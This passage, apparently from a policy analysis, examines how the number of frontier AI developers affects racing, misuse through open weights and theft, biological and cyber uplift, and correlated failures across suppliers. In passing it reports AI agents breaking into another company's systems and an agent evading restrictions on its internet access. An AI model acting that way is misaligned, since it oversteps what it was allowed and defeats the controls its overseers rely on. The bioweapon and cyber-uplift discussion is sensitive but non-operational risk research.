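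Such clauses directly link the number of developers to safety, because any one careless rival can trigger them. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that a developer's clause will apply is 10 per cent with one rival, 34 per cent with four and 77 per cent with 14. However, a clause does not oblige a company to relax anything, and it may be more honest than an unconditional promise that the company would break under pressure.

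In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the race in which teams know one another's capabilities, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If having more developers makes large leads rarer, it also makes such a pause less likely.

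*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion column in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. This fits the theory that rivalry makes developers less careful, but the companies may also have moved their thresholds because the first versions were badly designed. Nobody can observe what they would have done with fewer rivals.

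The training pauses of 2026 are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which competition prevents any company from pausing alone. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks around the same time. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, along with most other work in which those models used tools, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access.

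Each company paused because of failures in its own systems, which threatened its reputation and exposed it to legal action. Tsoy expects companies to take precautions against this kind of harm. The pauses don't show that a company would stop because of a danger that falls mainly on others. OpenAI complained that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that pausing alone for months would be much harder than pausing for weeks.

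In September, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The essay came after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over what Coxon saw as the industry's disregard for the risks, according to The Business Times. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh write that more than 1,300 people had signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow frontier development. They add that critics thought intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

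The support was quick, which fits the idea that a few leaders can coordinate easily, but none of them committed to a particular speed. The firmest promise was about monitoring. Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could shorten the delay that makes slowing down difficult to sustain, but only if they can tell competitors, and not just the company they inspect, how far that company has got.

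On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
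- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development, so in the paper's model it would leave the incentive to race unchanged. Audits could still reduce the risk by making companies devote more resources to safety. If three developers raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if they didn't respond to the improved safety by putting more compute into research. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, it would be about 4 per cent.

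The accord also covers only part of the field. Five of its six signatories are near-frontier developers, but Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which were about five and six months behind the leaders in May, did not sign. If American companies slowed down enough to lose more time than that, the Chinese developers could catch up with them. This gives the signatories a reason to avoid any limit on speed that doesn't apply abroad.

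Agreement among the signatories weakened once the proposals became burdensome. Meta and Nvidia, which had both signed, objected to rules like those in Anthropic's draft bill and to the self-regulatory body that Anthropic was preparing with OpenAI and Google. The six companies were few enough to agree on voluntary audits, but not on who should be able to stop a training run.

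## Misuse and the spread of access

Even if every company that signed the White House accord refused to help with a biological weapon, an attacker could still use an equally capable model from a company that didn't sign. The risk of misuse therefore depends less on how careful the average developer is than on the least protected model that is capable enough to be dangerous.

Suppose that five developers offer such models. Four have safeguards that each stop 99 per cent of would-be attackers, while the fifth's stop only 50 per cent. The average is 89 per cent. But an attacker can try all five, and if the safeguards fail independently, together they stop only 48 per cent of attackers. Adding ten more developers with 99 per cent safeguards would raise the average to 96 per cent but lower the share of attackers stopped to 43 per cent. With only the original five developers, improving the fifth's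 safeguards to 99 per cent would raise the share stopped to 95 per cent.

### From attempts to attacks

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk of a biological attack into stages, using a model with six parameters. A simpler version is enough to show where the number of developers matters:

- A is the number of people who attempt an attack in a year.
- p is each person's chance of success without AI, before any outside safeguards.
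- g is the share of those people who get access to a dangerous model without effective protection.
- u is the uplift, expressed here as the number by which access multiplies a person's chance of success.
- m is the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the remaining safeguards, such as police work and checks on orders for dangerous materials.

The expected number of successful attacks a year is then:

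A × p × m × (1 + g(u − 1))

The number of developers, N, mainly affects g, the share of would-be attackers who have access to AI. If access multiplies an attacker's expected number of attacks by 1.4 (u = 1.4), raising g from 20 to 100 per cent increases the expected total by 30 per cent. If u is 5, the same change increases it by 178 per cent. Wider access is therefore a serious problem only if AI helps attackers a lot.

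AI could also increase the number of attempted attacks, because more people might try if they thought they could succeed. GovAI warns that future systems may help attackers get around existing defences, which would raise m.

### The first unprotected release

A developer that runs its own model can ban users and improve its safeguards after release, but it permanently loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. The number of organisations training near-frontier models therefore affects access mainly by changing when the first dangerous model becomes available without effective safeguards.

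Suppose that N developers reach the dangerous level at the same time, and each would release its model unprotected at a random moment in the next 24 months. The chance that a given developer has not done so after t months is 1 − t/24, so the chance that none of them has is (1 − t/24)^N. Adding up this chance over the 24 months gives the average wait for the first release:

24 / (N + 1) months

The wait is 12 months with one developer, six with three and two with 11. Defenders lose six months when the number of developers rises from one to three, but only four more when it rises from three to 11. A twelfth developer would shorten the wait by about five days.

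This assumes that every developer will eventually release an unprotected model. In the last column of the table, each developer instead has a 10 per cent chance of doing so within the 24 months.

| Developers | Average wait if all release | Average unprotected time if all release | Average unprotected time if each has a 10% chance of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 1.2 months |
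| 3 | 6 months | 18 months | 3.4 months |
| 11 | 2 months | 22 months | 9.6 months |

The number of developers matters much more when releases are rare. Going from 1 developer to 11 multiplies the unprotected time by eight, because there is a good chance that nobody else has already released a model.

Developers differ widely in their release policies. One company that published everything could by itself determine when access becomes widespread, whereas ten new companies would hardly affect the timing if they kept their weights private and guarded them well. Several Chinese developers already publish the weights of their best models, so a change in their policies would probably affect access more than another closed developer would.

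Open-weight developers can also reduce a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A version trained without this precaution scored 90.5 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 81.0 per cent for the public version. This modest reduction delays attackers only if other developers of equally capable open-weight models do the same.

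After one model is released, a second with the same capability gives attackers another choice but little extra help. A more capable model, however, may enable new kinds of attack. With more developers, the first release of each such model could come sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

### Stolen models

Theft can also end the period in which a dangerous model is protected. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. If, for illustration, each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of losing a dangerous model to theft, the chance of at least one theft in two years would be 10 per cent with one developer, 26 per cent with three and 68 per cent with 11.

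Thieves can choose which developer to steal model weights from, so a new developer with poor security adds more risk than one with good security. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring developers to secure their weights. Each company largely decides how well to protect them.

Theft usually gives fewer people access than a public release. A government that steals a model to catch up with a rival has good reason not to share it with terrorists. But theft can happen earlier, while the developer is still testing the model or has restricted it to a few customers. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, an attacker gains nothing from theft.

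### Cheaper training

Even if nobody publishes or steals a dangerous model, other organisations will eventually be able to train their own. Pilz and colleagues explain this with two conversions. Hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. If i is the amount invested, f_h is the first conversion and f_a is the second, a model's performance is:

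p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here p stands for performance, not an attacker's chance of success. Both conversions improve over time, with two results:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more organisations can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, so organisations that were already ahead can move further ahead.

Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for such image classifiers about every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost would halve every six and a half months, and a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later. Language models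 may not follow the same rates, but the cost of training them to a given level of performance is also falling.

Leading developers usually discover a dangerous capability first because they can spend the most on training. By the time smaller developers reproduce it, the leaders may have more capable models to use in defence. They also widen their lead by keeping some of their improvements secret and increasing their spending.

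The number of developers near the frontier can therefore stay the same while the number that can build a model above a fixed level of danger keeps rising. Keeping a company away from the frontier only delays when it can build such a model.

Pilz and colleagues identify two exceptions to the leaders' advantage. First, in some tasks, better performance eventually stops being useful, so smaller developers can catch up. Second, some specialised biological models need very little compute. The version of the protein-structure model AlphaFold that they cite took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the language model GPT-3. A count of near-frontier developers would not include an organisation that trained a dangerous model of this size.

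### How quickly others matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos #2*). The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

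Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Attacks on industrial systems are more likely to injure people than most attacks on office networks. However, the networks in AISI's first tests had no active defenders, so those results do not show what the model could do against a well-protected target.

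Rival companies caught up quickly. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had cyber abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's within weeks, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic had expected many other companies to produce models of this class within six to 12 months.

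Open-weight models took longer. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined one such model, made by Moonshot. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in July, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. But it completed a full simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

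Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that another open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of Mythos Preview by about September, roughly five months after Anthropic's announcement. Lambert writes about open models and says he is not a cyber expert. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also suggests that GLM-5.3 may not quite have caught up.

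Some of the showcased abilities had been available even earlier. AISLE, a security company, gave eight other models the code containing one of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. All eight identified it, including a small open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But finding a flaw in a short, preselected piece of code is much easier than searching an entire operating system for one.

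The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders weeks before a competitor's model had similar abilities, and probably about half a year before anyone could download a model that did. The longer period is more relevant to misuse because the competitor's model still had safeguards.

Lambert first argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He became less confident after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October, which some called "Black October". The disruption he describes mainly affected companies that run large digital products, and he reports no mass-casualty attack. A few weeks is too short to rule one out, especially since organisations such as hospitals and power companies may take much longer to repair their systems.

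### How much AI helps with biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but it requires physical work that a language model can't do. The best direct evidence on how much AI helps comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers asked 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to carry out five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

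The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

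The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did slightly better on several other measures. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, although this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI generally got further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more tentative because the model was not part of the trial's original plan.

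The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It also tested only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The completion rates are therefore a poor estimate of how many novices could succeed on their own. The study could also have missed ways in which AI helps, for example with planning.

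The participants may also not have used the models as well as possible. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A trial with the much stronger models of late 2026, or with more experienced users, might find a larger effect.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, found a clearer benefit in a study done entirely on computers. Non-experts with language models did better than those with only the internet on nearly all the biological tasks, and they outperformed experts on several tests. Nearly 90 per cent reported no meaningful difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that AI has so far helped novices more with knowledge than with practical skill. Most developers'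 tests leave out the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues.

### What forecasters expect

Researchers have had to rely on expert judgement to estimate how uplift affects the risk of mass casualties. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

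The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also estimated the annual risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put it at 1.25 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if frontier models had closed weights and strong protection against misuse, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders. In their view, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the 0.4 per cent estimate does not show how much each measure contributes, so it can't be used as evidence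 for closed weights alone.

A later survey shows how uncertain such estimates are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Active Site's trial. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists among them predicted 40 per cent.

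The forecasters initially put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. When they made that estimate, AI had already passed the virology test that participants in the first survey had predicted would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the results suggest that the 1.5 per cent estimate was too high or not widely shared. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median to 0.2 per cent.

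They also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the risk in that case was 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold increase in novices' success multiplied the original estimate of 0.3 per cent by 2.3. This would happen if about a third of the original risk came from people who depended on such skills and the rest did not change. The forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which wider access for novices would affect much less.

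### Limiting access

The case for keeping dangerous AI from spreading starts from the fact that some people want to commit mass murder and only one has to succeed. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a policy modelled partly on nuclear non-proliferation. According to the summary in Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make those models less useful to attackers.

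In the formula for misuse, these measures reduce g, the share of attackers with access. They help most if AI gives attackers a large uplift and society has few other defences. Biology may fit, because a better model may not quickly find a treatment for a disease that a weaker one helped create. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards once people run a model on their own hardware. This makes it more important to prevent the release.

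Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that the danger is serious but thinks that indefinite control is the wrong goal. Restricting the most advanced models at any given time is feasible because they need huge numbers of chips, but restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, becomes harder every year as the cost of developing it falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

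Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She wants governments to use this time to check DNA orders, develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and help critical infrastructure operators improve their security. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including keeping new frontier models private for a time. In practice, her disagreement with advocates of stricter control is partly about how long the restrictions should last.

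In the model of random releases, faster preparation could shorten the world's exposure to danger. Suppose that three developers would each release an unprotected model within 24 months, and that defenders need nine months to prepare. The world would be exposed for an average of 3.9 months before its defences were ready. Having one developer instead of three would cut this to 1.7 months. Cutting the preparation time to three months would reduce it to half a month, and even with 11 developers, it would be only 1.4 months. Speeding up preparation helps less when it takes years. If defenders needed three years, they would have to finish six months sooner to match the benefit of having one developer instead of three.

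Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She also limits her argument to misuse and doesn't apply it to the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

### Preparing for wide access

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks useful applications. They recommend reducing the harm that follows from a given amount of access, which in the formula mostly means lowering m.

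Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect restrictions to delay the spread of AI by a few months at most, because the methods of building it are well known and there is no equivalent of enriched uranium to control. Governments would need more and more power over what people may publish and build to keep the restrictions working. If access control were society's main defence, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it.

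Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen many separate defences, and they cite the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to get programs that find software flaws much faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but so could software makers, who had better access to their own code and repaired many flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind did considerable damage before defenders adapted. They also think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face a real danger from AI now.

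Defenders also gain from access to AI. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws before criminals had an equivalent model, and Anthropic said it had already found thousands. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder. Having more developers could make such tools cheaper and easier to obtain, which would offset some of the extra risk from attackers.

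But finding a flaw protects people only after someone has fixed it on every important system, while an attacker needs only one vulnerable system. The history of software is also an uncertain guide to biology, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day but can't distribute a vaccine that quickly.

The most practical defences against biological attacks may be at the points where an attacker needs something physical. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and the experts in the 2025 survey expected such checks to help. The checks would work whichever developer's model an attacker used, or if they used none. But according to the Belfer Center, existing American rules do not bind all private suppliers. A customer refused by one company can try another, so the least careful DNA supplier can undermine the others, just as the least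 careful AI developer can undermine other developers.

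## How concentration can raise the risk

An attacker needs only one badly protected model, so extra developers make misuse easier. But concentration can raise the risk of disasters that happen only when many services fail at once. If one hospital's computers stop working, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, unless its computers have failed too.

Suppose that all critical services depend on AI, and that each developer's model has a 2 per cent chance a year of failing for all its users. Suppose also that a disaster happens if more than 30 per cent of critical services fail at once. With one supplier, the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent a year. With ten equal suppliers that fail independently, a disaster requires at least four to fail. The chance of exactly k failures in a year is C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k suppliers from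 ten. Summed from k = 4 to k = 10, this gives about 0.003 per cent. This is too high, because it counts failures that happen months apart as simultaneous.

If any single failure is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster rises from 2 per cent with one supplier to 18.3 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) with ten. The last column of the table adds a flaw that makes all the suppliers fail together, which accounts for 0.2 percentage points of each supplier's 2 per cent.

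| Equal suppliers | Any one failure is enough | More than 30% must fail, independent failures | More than 30% must fail, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 0.57% | 0.66% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.003% | 0.20% |

Even if harm occurs only when a failure reaches 30 per cent of users, going from one supplier to three nearly triples the risk, because each of the three still serves a third of users. The risk falls only with a fourth supplier, when each serves a quarter. Real harm would not jump so sharply at 30 per cent, but a market of two or three suppliers could still have more sources of failure than a market of one, with each failure reaching a large share of users.

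Unequal shares can also cancel the benefit of having several suppliers. If six suppliers have 40, 30, 15, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of critical services, the chance of a disaster is 2.2 per cent, slightly higher than with a single supplier. The largest supplier can cause a disaster alone. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have about 80 per cent of the market for the models that other companies build on.

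Spreading services over more suppliers replaces rare, large breakdowns with frequent, small ones. The average amount of failure stays the same, since each service still has a 2 per cent chance of losing its AI. Whether spreading them lowers the risk therefore depends on the casualty threshold. A failure in a tenth of a country's hospitals might well harm more than 50 people, in which case ten suppliers are worse than one. Killing a million people by disabling services would probably require far more of them to fail at once. An engineered virus could kill that many with help from a single model, so its danger does not depend on how many services fail together.

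### Why users choose the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies what happens when competitors all rely on one algorithm. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then take turns in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

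If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it might find a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can find it rational to use the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. This loss occurs even without a sudden breakdown.

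*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. This result is limited to hiring, where no failure resembles every hospital losing its computers on the same day.

The incentive to choose the same model applies to hospitals more clearly than the size of the loss does. A hospital choosing between a model with a 2 per cent chance of failure and one with a 3 per cent chance will sensibly choose the first. If every hospital does so, there is a 2 per cent chance that they all fail together. That chance would be 0.06 per cent if half the hospitals used the worse model and the two models failed independently, but no hospital has a reason to choose the worse model.

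### Whether different models fail independently

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. In the other set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

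After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If dangerous failures follow the same pattern, models from a new developer near the frontier would fail less independently of existing models than we might expect from a separate company.

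Random guessing is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and some questions are faulty. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong out of about 12,000, partly because of flaws in the test.

The risk of a widespread breakdown depends more on the chance that every model fails at once than on how similar any two models are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed the same 16 questions out of 480, or 3.3 per cent. A standard statistical method based on correlations between pairs of models' errors predicted 0.11 per cent. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each provider. Measuring only pairs could therefore underestimate joint failures about thirtyfold. The result does not mean that 3.3 per cent of failures in hospitals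 would be universal, because very hard questions are too hard for any of the models.

Other results vary with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. But when something unlikely happens, sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction, so a good part of this correlation is weak evidence of shared flaws. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Anthropic's and Google's models on 62 other tasks. Within a group of models that did worse on those tasks, the average correlation was 0.90.

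A weaker model may sometimes provide a more independent check than a second leading model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight models was 0.07. The experiment does not show why, but a hospital that wanted a backup with different weaknesses might do better with a model from a developer excluded from a count of frontier organisations.

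Asking several models at once is not a reliable remedy either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3 per cent right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

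These tests all measure mistakes on questions rather than failures that injure people, so they can't be used to estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause in the beta-factor model. But they make a β of zero hard to believe. In the table, a β of 0.1 raises the risk with ten suppliers more than sixtyfold, from 0.003 to 0.20 per cent, which is still a tenth of the risk with one supplier. Having more developers can therefore protect against widespread failure even when their models share some flaws, but far less than it would if their failures were independent.

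### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The software tried to read memory beyond the area it was meant to use, which crashed Windows. Staff often had to repair the computers by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99 per cent of them back online.

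Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The outage still led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and disrupted banks, ports and emergency services, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A supplier with a small share of all users can have a much larger share of the users whose failure would harm other people.

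Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned American hospitals' internet connections before, during and after the outage. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days.

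This exceeds the 30 per cent threshold in the example, yet nobody has linked the outage to a mass-casualty incident. Most of the hospitals lost only some services, usually for hours. The researchers measured lost connections, not deaths, so their results show how widely a single supplier's mistake can spread but not how many people it harms. They could not tell whether staff had found a way around the problem, and they studied only hospitals that used one company's patient records system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that the damage from such a failure depends on which functions stop, for how long, and what people can use instead.

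CrowdStrike was not a monopoly, and the outage spread so far partly because the update went to millions of machines at once. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates in stages, so an update must work on one group of computers before it goes to the next. A single AI developer could do the same and reduce failures that affect many users at once, even without new competitors. But staged releases catch only flaws that appear quickly, so a model that gave dangerous advice in rare circumstances could pass every stage.

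Customers can also protect themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that most companies building on AI models keep a backup from another provider ready. A backup works well against a crash, because customers notice it and switch. It is much less useful if a model recommends the wrong drug doses and nobody notices. And if a supplier with 40 per cent of the market fails, its customers could overload the other suppliers by all switching at once. The first failure would then spread even if the models had no flaw in common.

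### Larger suppliers make better targets

The 2 per cent failure rate may depend on how many institutions use a supplier. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a shared supplier becomes more valuable to attackers as more institutions depend on it, and above some number a rational attacker concentrates on that supplier. Suppose an attack costs c, succeeds with probability q and is worth v to the attacker for each institution it disables. The attack is profitable on average if more than c/(qv) institutions use the supplier. If that threshold is 300 and 1,000 hospitals are split equally among suppliers, attacking one supplier is profitable when there are up to three, but not when there are four with 250 hospitals each.

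A larger supplier can spend more on security, which raises c and lowers q. Someone who wants to kill people may not make this calculation at all, and could consider 250 hospitals enough.

Britain's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). Britain also has a regime for supervising outside companies on which many financial firms depend. The regime is meant to prevent financial crises rather than deaths, but regulators could supervise hospitals' AI suppliers in a similar way, however many developers there are.

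### Fewer developers with more compute

Merging developers could bring dangerous capabilities sooner by putting more chips into one project. In the three-company scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips double the pace at a given level of capability. If the companies had equal compute, pooled it all and still put half into research, the 18-month race would shorten to about 12 and a half months under the model's formula, leaving safety researchers and people preparing defences five and a half months less.

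The merged project would not have to go that fast. With no domestic competitor to beat, it could choose the much slower pace that a common rule produces in the same model. Pooling chips also speeds up research only if the project uses them for research, and it could use them to serve customers instead.

In Forethought's comparison of one Western AGI project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a single project to gain from pooled compute but lose some of that gain to bureaucracy and a smaller variety of ideas. If the single project were still faster, the United States would have a larger lead over China and could pause at the most dangerous stage. However, China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had centralised AI to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

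### Less outside scrutiny

Rival developers have the expertise to find faults in one another's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. If each of four rivals had a 20 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, and they searched independently, at least one would find it 59 per cent of the time. A single project would lack this protection. The real benefit of having rivals is probably smaller, because developers that have similar models or use the same testing contractor are likely to miss the same flaws.

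Hadshar and Davidson note that a single project could publish its risk analyses and accept legal limits on its authority. But it would do so as a matter of policy rather than to survive against competitors, and a powerful project could abandon that policy.

Competitors can usually examine only what a company has released. Independent evaluators working inside the company could see more, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Such evaluations don't require a second developer, so preventing accidents through scrutiny may depend more on outsiders' access than on the number of developers. Having several developers does, however, make it easier to find evaluators with the right skills who don't work for the project they are evaluating.

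### Seizing power by force

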